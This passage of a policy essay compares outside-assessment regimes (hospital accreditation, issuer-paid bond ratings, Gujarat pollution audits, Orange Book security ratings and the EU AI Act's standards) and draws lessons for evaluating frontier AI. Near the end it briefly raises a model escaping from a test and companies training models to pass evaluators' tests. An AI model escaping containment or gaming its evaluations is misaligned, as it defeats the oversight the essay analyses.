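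The study can't show what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals, because state agencies were supposed to inspect the comparison group against the federal conditions. It's doubtful that they did so thoroughly. *Hospital Quality*, a late-1990s report by the federal health department's inspector general, found that the country's 1,442 non-accredited hospitals received too little attention from outside reviewers. Hospitals also choose whether to seek accreditation, as factory owners chose whether to insure their boilers. In 1980 about 70% of unaccredited hospitals in Medicare had fewer than 50 beds, compared with 13% of accredited ones. Adjusting for patients' illnesses doesn't remove every difference between small and large hospitals.

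*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, is more favourable. Of the 24 studies of patients' outcomes it found, 15 reported positive effects, five reported no effect and none reported an overall negative effect. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and the comparisons that found lower death rates came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's.

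*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that patients in Danish hospitals that were highly compliant with the standards were less likely to die within 30 days than those in less compliant ones, though no less likely to be readmitted urgently. This is some evidence that inspectors can tell better hospitals from worse ones. It is weaker evidence that inspections make hospitals better, since a well-run hospital may find it easier both to treat patients well and to satisfy inspectors.

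### Did the first standard fix inspectors' attention on paperwork?

The College's one-page standard became an 18-page manual in 1926, and the Commission's manual reached 152 pages in 1970 and 750 in 2012. McGeary finds that the 1970 version still dealt mainly with how hospitals were organised and run rather than how they performed.

The Commission did try to assess patient care more directly. In 1976 it required each hospital to carry out a set number of medical audits, which reviewed past cases against explicit criteria. Hospitals treated the audits as a formality, and they had little effect on how doctors practised. In 1979 the Commission dropped the quota and instead required hospitals to find and correct problems in their own care. In 1982 it cited 1,150 hospitals for 12,000 faults, more than 60% of which concerned the new requirement. By 1988 it conceded that medical research did not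 yet offer enough tested indicators for every area of practice.

That admission suggests the College's choice in 1919 was not the main reason inspectors kept looking at organisation and records. Nearly seventy years later, the Commission still lacked measures of results good enough to replace them.

The federal conditions are a clearer case of a thin standard that was slow to change. Officials wrote them in a few months to match the Commission's 1965 standards and did not significantly revise them for twenty years. They published a new draft in 1980 after considering more than 2,000 comments, but the Reagan administration withdrew it in January 1981 and did not complete its own version until 1986. In the Federal Register (1997), the government was still announcing plans to focus the conditions on outcomes. *Improving quality assurance for institutional providers* (2000), from MedPAC, which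 advises Congress on Medicare, described them as primarily structural requirements. Within weeks of Medicare's start, by contrast, the Commission had decided to raise its own standards, because the government had taken over guaranteeing the minimum.

A similar page for AI companies might require complete records of safety tests, regular reviews of incidents and a named person with the power to stop a release. An outside evaluator could check these without knowing how dangerous a model is. It would be risky to make such a page the legal limit on what a regulator may require, as Congress did with hospitals. The page should also require companies to record what happens after release, so that researchers can test whether the companies that passed had fewer serious incidents. The College asked hospitals for follow-up records in 1919, but three-quarters of the outcome studies in the 2021 review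 date from 2015 or later.

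## Who pays the assessor: bond ratings and pollution audits

Bond-rating agencies had sold their grades to investors since 1909, but in the early 1970s, a few years after hospitals started paying for their own inspections, they began charging the companies whose bonds they graded. The agencies defined the grades themselves both before and after the switch, so the switch gives some idea of the effect of payment alone.

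Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat allow the opposite comparison. The state already had numerical limits on emissions and standard procedures for measuring them. Researchers kept these the same and changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

### Moody's grades had no official definition

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower usually knows more than the buyer about whether the loan will be repaid. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* traces published ratings to John Moody, who began grading bonds, mostly those of railroads, in 1909. The firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924. They all sold manuals to investors, who had little other information because companies did not yet have to publish standardised accounts.

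*The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) reports that Moody's first grades drew largely on public information but still affected prices. If Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began demanding a higher return for holding it. They were risking money on grades that had no legal force and no agreed definition. Their belief in Moody doesn't prove he was right, but they could compare his grades with later defaults and stop buying his manual.

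Regulators then wrote the grades into their rules. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later required insurers to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, and pension regulators adopted similar rules in the 1970s. S&P nevertheless warned users in a disclaimer not to rely on its ratings for any investment decision.

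In 1975 the SEC, the American securities regulator, wanted to tie securities firms' capital requirements to ratings too, but worried that a bogus agency might sell top grades to anyone who paid. It created a list of recognised agencies and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch on it. The list was in effect a form of accreditation, but for three decades the SEC didn't define what an agency had to do to qualify. It added only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the list to the original three.

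These rules also make it harder to judge the agencies by their customers' behavior. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a rating can move prices without conveying any information if regulations require investors to act on it. A bank that bought only highly rated bonds in 1980 may have done so because it trusted the agencies or because the law required it.

### When borrowers began to pay

Nobody has established why the agencies started charging borrowers, but White lists several possible reasons. Cheap photocopying may have threatened sales of the manuals, because investors could copy a friend's. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 may have made borrowers willing to pay for ratings to reassure investors, though White notes that frightened investors should have been willing to pay more too. The agencies may have realised that borrowers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and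 insurers. The change may also have been partly chance, since either side of the market can pay in some information businesses, such as newspapers.

A borrower who disliked a grade could now take its business to an agency that graded more generously. This is called the issuer-pays problem because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, to measure the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974, so until then the two agencies graded the same bonds under different payment arrangements. A recession or a change in the bond market should have affected both agencies, so it should not have changed the gap between their grades.

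S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before July 1974, then rose to match them. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. They estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. These figures imply a typical issue of about $51 million.

S&P raised its grades only for bonds that would probably bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those with weaker credit. That pattern fits issuers having gained bargaining power, and is hard to explain by a general softening at S&P. But the study covers only one agency and one switch, and using Moody's as a benchmark can't rule out the effect of some other change that S&P made in 1974.

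The higher ratings that issuer-paid agencies give may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share more information, including nonpublic information, with agencies they hire. It found that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and came earlier, relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later.

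The two studies are compatible, because an agency can learn more about its customers and still round up the ratings of the profitable ones. The rise in ratings among weaker borrowers could reflect either private information, which matters most when repayment is in doubt, or a conflict of interest. The link with fees fits a conflict of interest better. The comparison is therefore good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but not that investors were worse informed as a result.

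### Why mortgage bonds were different

White thinks the agencies' concern for their reputations kept the conflict of interest in check for about thirty years. The agencies rated thousands of companies and governments, so they could do without any one customer, and outside analysts could spot a foolish grade on an ordinary company's bond. Jiang and colleagues found an effect from the start, but it was a fifth of a rating category, which is too small for an outsider to notice in a single bond.

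These safeguards were much weaker for mortgage bonds. Financial firms pooled home loans and sold bonds repaid from the homeowners' payments. Only a few firms assembled such bonds, so an agency that offended one could lose a lot of business. The bonds were also too complicated for outsiders to catch errors quickly, and the agencies earned higher profit margins on rating them. Moody's lost customers when it tightened its standards in a similar market, for bonds backed by commercial property loans.

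American house prices stopped rising in mid-2006, and many homeowners defaulted. The agencies' assumptions turned out to be far too optimistic, especially for bonds based on loans made in 2005 and 2006. The bonds collapsed in price, the agencies downgraded them, and the financial institutions that held them suffered disastrous losses.

Some of these errors may have been honest, but even honest errors would have tended to make ratings too high, because the issuer chose the agency. Suppose three agencies estimate that 2%, 4% and 6% of the loans in a pool will default, and the true figure is 4%. If the issuer hires the agency that estimated 2%, investors see a rating that is too high even though nobody has lied. An issuer can gain more by shopping around when there is less agreement on how to measure a risk.

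There is also evidence that incentives affected the analysts' judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bonds assembled from other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged these bonds more accurately than its ratings team, which had closer ties to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

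According to a research summary in the Review of Finance, the agencies were similarly most optimistic about whichever kind of bond earned them the most. In 2005 they earned about 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes mortgage bonds, as from corporate bonds.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends charging issuers for ratings, points out that higher-rated mortgage bonds still defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. The agencies therefore still had some ability to tell safer bonds from riskier ones. But regulators used the ratings as thresholds for what a bank could buy or how much capital it needed, so each rating had to match the bond's actual risk as well as rank it correctly against other bonds.

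White blames these regulations more than the issuer-pays model, because they ensured that the agencies' mistakes would spread through the financial system. He proposes that regulators stop relying on ratings and make each institution justify the safety of its own bonds. He also notes that the agencies were slow to downgrade failing companies long before issuers paid them, so changing who pays would probably not fix every problem.

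Charging investors for ratings again would bring back a different conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a company's bonds may want a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports research in which raters paid by investors favoured their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Victorian company auditors who owned shares had a similar reason to make the accounts look good.

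### Gujarat had limits, methods and qualified auditors

The High Court of Gujarat introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce the state's limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire certified auditors to measure their smoke and waste water in three seasons of the year. The auditors reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The limit for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

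The auditors had rules too. Each team needed four members with specified degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. On paper, then, Gujarat had criteria, methods, competence requirements and some rules of conduct.

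But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator seldom checked the work. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

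Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a trial of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new arrangement |
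|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

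The colleges' staff measured the same pollutants at the same places in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor, and arrived unannounced. Near the end of the trial they also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where auditors had not been told to expect any checks. The particulate readings at those plants show how unreliable ordinary audits were:

| Particulates at plants with ordinary audits | Auditors' readings | Re-measurement |
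|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have chosen readings just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Particulates were an extreme case, but across all the pollutants 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters only that day, which would produce a gap even if the auditor was honest. But plants under the new arrangement also knew the date, and their gap was much smaller. Cleaning up for a visit also wouldn't explain why so many readings were just below the limit.

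### What the new arrangement changed

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully at the plants where they faced random assignment and checks, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors. But auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% on re-measurement.

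Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

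The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, apparently because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants slightly above it. Honest reports gave plants a reason to pollute less only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

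Random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee and re-measurement all began together, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. The bonus came a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported then jumped. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so another change that year could have caused the jump.

The parts probably depend on each other. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win customers by being lenient. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would be tempted to invent the results.

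Gujarat's clear pollution limits did not prevent auditors from filing false reports. Changing how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, all at the same time, eliminated most of those reports. This doesn't show that auditors can do without technical standards, because every plant in the trial had numerical limits and the colleges needed the standard measurement procedures to catch inaccurate auditors.

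### Who adopted these remedies

The regulator approved the new system in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. The system includes random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, according to J-PAL. An assessed company can therefore pay for its own assessment without choosing the assessor or negotiating the fee. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for random assignment.

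The United States considered a similar remedy for bond ratings. After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a government body choose which agency rated each new mortgage bond or other structured product. Congress told the SEC to study the idea and, in effect, to adopt it unless the SEC settled on an alternative (Inside Mortgage Finance, *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*, 2012). The SEC's December 2012 report compared Franken's proposal with other ways of paying agencies and with changes to an existing programme and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step.

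Random assignment is less efficient when an assessor needs a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who must learn a company's books, might need assignments lasting several years. An AI evaluator who must learn a company's internal systems would probably need a long assignment too.

### Re-checking smoke and re-checking an AI model

The colleges in Gujarat could sample the same chimney ten days after the auditor and get a result in the same units. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little. But if an auditor's readings were lower than the colleges' at plant after plant, chance was not a plausible explanation.

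Evaluators whom AI companies choose and pay have similar reasons to be lenient, but leniency is harder to detect in their work. Suppose one team concludes that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and another concludes that it can. The second team may have asked better questions, given the model more tools or spent another month on the problem. Without an agreed method, a reader can't tell from the disagreement whether the first team was dishonest, unskilled or measuring something else. A bonus for matching the second team's answer might then reward evaluators for guessing what that team will conclude.

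A second team can still re-check part of an AI evaluator's work, and in one respect this is easier than in Gujarat. An AI company can keep an exact copy of a model, but a pollution auditor cannot go back and sample last week's smoke. The second team could give that copy the same tasks with the same tools and compare the number of successes with the published figure. This would expose invented or selectively reported results if the first team had kept full records. It would not show whether the tasks were a good test of danger.

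## When the standard came first: computer security ratings and the EU AI Act

The US Defense Department wrote its criteria for secure computers before it rated any commercial products against them. It published the criteria in August 1983 and announced the first ratings in 1984. The European Union planned the same order for high-risk AI systems. European standards bodies would write the technical details, and then the AI Act's obligations would take effect. The standards ran late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations by a year or more.

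### What the Orange Book required

Military computers of the 1960s ran in locked vaults, one job at a time. By 1970 the armed forces wanted machines that many people could use at once, including people without security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's airlift command, which flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally had to keep one secret. An expert panel concluded that no available technology could make it safe to keep secret files on a computer shared with uncleared users.

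The department spent much of the 1970s paying contractors for experimental secure systems. Late in the decade it decided instead to write criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies already sold. It opened an evaluation centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. The centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a departmental standard.

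The book sorted computers into seven classes. Lipner's history includes counts of completed evaluations:

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that met no higher class) | None |
| C1 | Users could keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of each user's actions, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" that users could not override | 28 |
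| B2 | A structured design, a formal model of the security rules, and a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The largest step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explains that in a B1 system, the owner of a file marked "secret" can't share it with somebody who lacks that clearance. A B1 system also had to stop programs from copying secret text into files that uncleared people could read, since a cleared user might unknowingly run a malicious program.

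The centre expected companies to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then build the B2 to A1 systems it really wanted.

### Clear criteria still needed interpreting

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988) described how an evaluation worked. A company first sent a proposal with evidence that somebody would buy the product, and the centre could decline if it lacked staff. Evaluators then studied the design on paper, with little hands-on use of the product, and estimated which rating class the product might reach. A review board checked that evaluators were applying the criteria consistently.

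For the formal evaluation, the company had to stop developing the release. The evaluators analysed the release's hardware, software and documents, tested it themselves and, for some classes, tried to break into it. They then published a final report and added the product to a public list. Evaluators came from the government and from federally funded research centres, so a company could not choose a lenient one as bond issuers could.

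The criteria were less clear than companies had expected. A 1982 draft had named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. IBM's security product RACF had been the draft's example for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. RACF apparently did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the computer too much.

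That requirement was at least written in the book. Others were open to argument, such as whether the rules on access to "named objects" covered the channels through which programs exchange messages. Evaluators and companies debated such questions in an online forum that received more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. An entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

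Evaluators also began demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required few. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers. These disputes were more about what the criteria meant than about whether a computer was secure, and publishing the criteria did not prevent them.

The centre completed 35 evaluations from 1984 to 1993 and 41 in the next five years. Some covered new versions of the same product, and only 15 of the 76 reached B2 or higher. Few customers wanted the stronger classes. In 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system because the market was too small. In a naval experiment, a system with mandatory labels was almost unusable for military email. MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) also describes eliminating every hidden channel as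 infeasible in practice.

In 1987 the government required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". More companies then obtained ratings, but at C2, which was meant as a starting point.

### A rating for Windows NT without its network

Microsoft signed an agreement with the centre in 1992 to have Windows NT evaluated for C2. Version 3.5 reached the list in June 1995, according to Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*. The rating applied only when it ran on a standalone computer, because evaluators were still working on its networking functions. Microsoft sold Windows NT Server as a "network operating system", so the rating excluded the functions that were the main reason to buy it.

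This restriction came partly from the criteria. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes explicitly addressed standalone systems. The centre later published a separate interpretation for networks. Microsoft also left some components out of the evaluation, saying they would have passed but omitting them would save time by reducing the NSA's workload.

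Buyers could find these limits in the public list and report, but at least one important buyer seems to have relied on the rating alone. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (September 1995) reported a challenge to Windows NT's security. The chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency was unaware of the report's conclusions and had approved NT installations. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," the officer told GCN, adding that NSA had just certified the system.

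According to Microsoft's support article, however, no operating system is ever C2 certified. Certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings, so each site has to obtain its own. The NSA had evaluated a product, but the officer treated the result as approval for installations the evaluators had never examined.

Windows NT 4.0 completed its C2 evaluation on 2 December 1999, according to a Microsoft announcement reposted in *Microsoft C2 bull again* (mea culpa, 1999). This time the rating covered networked as well as standalone use. The evaluation ended more than seven years after Microsoft's first agreement with the centre and about two months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

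Late ratings were hard to avoid because evaluators could not finish until the company froze the product. If a company releases a new version every 18 months and an evaluation takes three years, the company will be two versions ahead when the rating arrives. The centre had a procedure for adding modified components to an existing rating, which shortened the work for later versions. An AI evaluator who needed three years would face a worse problem, because companies release new models several times a year and often change the safeguards around them between releases.

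### What the ratings achieved, and what replaced them

Most major computer companies had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and features that C2 required, such as individual access controls and audit records, are now common. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them anyway. He credits the Orange Book with making companies take security more seriously but concludes that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Lipner reviewed the book before publication and later led a secure-development programme at Microsoft, so he had experience with both the standard and software development but was not a detached observer.

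The American scheme accepted only American companies' products, and other countries set up their own schemes. A company that sold in the United States and one of those countries had to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its main European counterpart. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and another nine accepted the results.

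This saved companies from repeating the process but did not make the ratings much more informative. Evaluators still demanded extensive design documents and issued frequent interpretations. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Lipner gives no counts, but the problem led the scheme's members to drop the detailed design reviews in favor of narrow lists of security features with specified tests. In 2014 the American branch said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

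The narrower tests should make evaluators' results easier to compare, but they cover less. A buyer can learn from them whether a login works as described, but not how hard the whole system is to break into.

The Orange Book drew on a decade of research, several prototypes and a mathematical model of how secrets could leak, but not on a record of evaluating commercial products. Underwriters Laboratories had built up such a record by testing similar appliances before it wrote requirements for them. The centre might have learned from a few years of unrated evaluations that customers would not use mandatory labels and that networks mattered more than standalone machines. But it might not have, since few people in 1983 foresaw how widely companies would connect their computers.

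### How the AI Act uses standards

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants, and others are components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act requires the maker of the hiring software to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figure and no test. It leaves such details to European standards bodies, in this order:

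1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write standards for the Act's requirements.
2. Their joint AI committee drafts the standards and submits them to a public enquiry.
3. The Commission reviews each published standard to see whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
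4. From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

This last step is the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies applies it to the Act's articles on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. A company may ignore the standards, but it must then show compliance by its own methods, and a regulator may disagree.

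Under the EU AI Act, the maker of hiring software assesses its own product. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. Article 43 lets the maker of a biometric system assess it alone if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist and the Commission hasn't issued specifications, the maker must use a notified body. For biometric systems, then, legislators made outside assessment a substitute for missing standards, which is close to the argument for letting evaluation come first.

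### Why the standards were late

The Commission's first request, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but none was ready by then. In *What happened*, a newsletter on the delay, Smith cites the subject's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and an already tight timetable as causes. The joint committee was also unusually large and diverse, which slowed consensus. It could not simply adopt existing international standards, because they did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

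In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The bodies aimed to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

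The shortcuts weakened the standards' authority, which comes partly from broad consensus. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had already questioned how open the joint committee's process was and whether its experts were varied enough.

The first standard for the Act was EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable under a Commission decision on 14 October. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply ten weeks earlier, on 2 August. The cybersecurity standard was further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and that publication was scheduled for January 2027.

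CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Like the American surgeons' one-page hospital standard, it deals with how an organisation runs itself. A maker of hiring software can use it to set up reviews and keep records, but still has to decide how accurate the software should be.

### The 2026 postponement

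On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk obligations to the availability of standards or other guidance. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance existed, and AI in regulated products a year after that decision.

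Parliament and the EU's governments chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the obligations for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines. Companies can now plan for these dates. A late standard will not automatically delay the law, though legislators could vote to postpone it again.

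According to the regulation, the delay happened mainly because standards and alternative guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance. By its account, keeping the original date would have made implementation much more expensive and left countries to interpret the rules differently.

Assessment bodies were scarce because member states were slow to designate the authorities that approve them. An assessor becomes a notified body only after such an authority has found it competent and notified the Commission. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of the assessors' trade association, TIC Council, complained that many states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. The association's members stood to earn fees from assessments, but the legal obstacle was real,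 and finishing the standards would not have removed it.

The 2026 regulation is meant to speed this up. Assessors who need approval under several product laws can submit a single application. Assessors already approved under those laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The regulation also lists the types of AI that an assessor can apply for approval to assess, including a category for emerging technologies such as AI agents. Authorities can therefore begin checking assessors' competence before the technical standards are finished.

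But the lack of assessors can't account for the whole postponement. Most stand-alone high-risk systems never needed a notified body, because their makers assess them. For those systems, the argument for delay is that standards, guidance and national regulators are missing.

Critics objected that the institutions' lateness would hurt consumers. One critic quoted by Euronews said legislators should make compliance easier instead of cutting consumer rights. The amended Act partly supports this objection, because a high-risk system already on the market when the obligations begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, so for applicants the software rejects, the delay could last much longer than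 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private employer's software has no such deadline.

The EU could have started with the duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records of how a system performs, and postponed the rest. Those records would also have helped the standards committee. There was a fair case for delay, because enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have required thousands of companies to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and a wrong guess would have hurt large companies less than small ones.

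### General-purpose models kept their dates

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier companies build. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not change that date. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

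No harmonised standard for evaluating such models existed when the duties took effect. Article 55 allows companies to rely on a code of practice until there is one. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. It was published in July 2025, and the Commission endorsed it. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

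The Code's safety and security chapter asks companies to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk (biological weapons, for example), experience testing models, and adequate information security. The company must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder for the company to train the model to pass their tests.

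A company can skip the external evaluation in two cases. One is when the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The other is when the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company's report to the Commission's AI Office must include any available reports from external evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or why it used none.

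The two halves of the Act therefore put standards and assessment in opposite orders:

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | European standards bodies, by consensus | Independent experts, in a code that the Commission endorsed |
| Effect of following it | The law presumes compliance | Companies can use it to show compliance, without a presumption |
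| Outside assessment | For biometric systems without standards, and for some regulated products | For each systemic risk, with two exceptions, at companies that follow the Code |
| If no assessor is available | A system that needs a certificate cannot get one | The company may proceed but must allow for the uncertainty |
| Obligations begin | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against standards. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in fields from hiring to medicine. Only a few companies build models with systemic risk, so the Commission can discuss a vague requirement with each of them. A code this general would be harder to apply to thousands of hiring tools.

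The Code mostly contains rules on evaluators' competence and conduct. It leaves each company to define how much risk is acceptable, just as early boiler insurers used their own limits. The company also selects the evaluator, so the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's pollution audits could recur. The company must explain its choice to the AI Office, but this is a weaker safeguard than assigning evaluators at random. The second exception gives a reluctant company a reason to search half-heartedly for an evaluator.

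The Commission can counter some of this with powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Appointing experts is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-measurements, because the experts could repeat a provider's external evaluation without depending on that provider for their next contract.

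The Commission may not be able to use these powers early enough. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A model could therefore cause harm inside the company that built it, or escape from a test, before the Commission had clear authority to examine it.

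## What outside evaluators of frontier AI have done without settled standards

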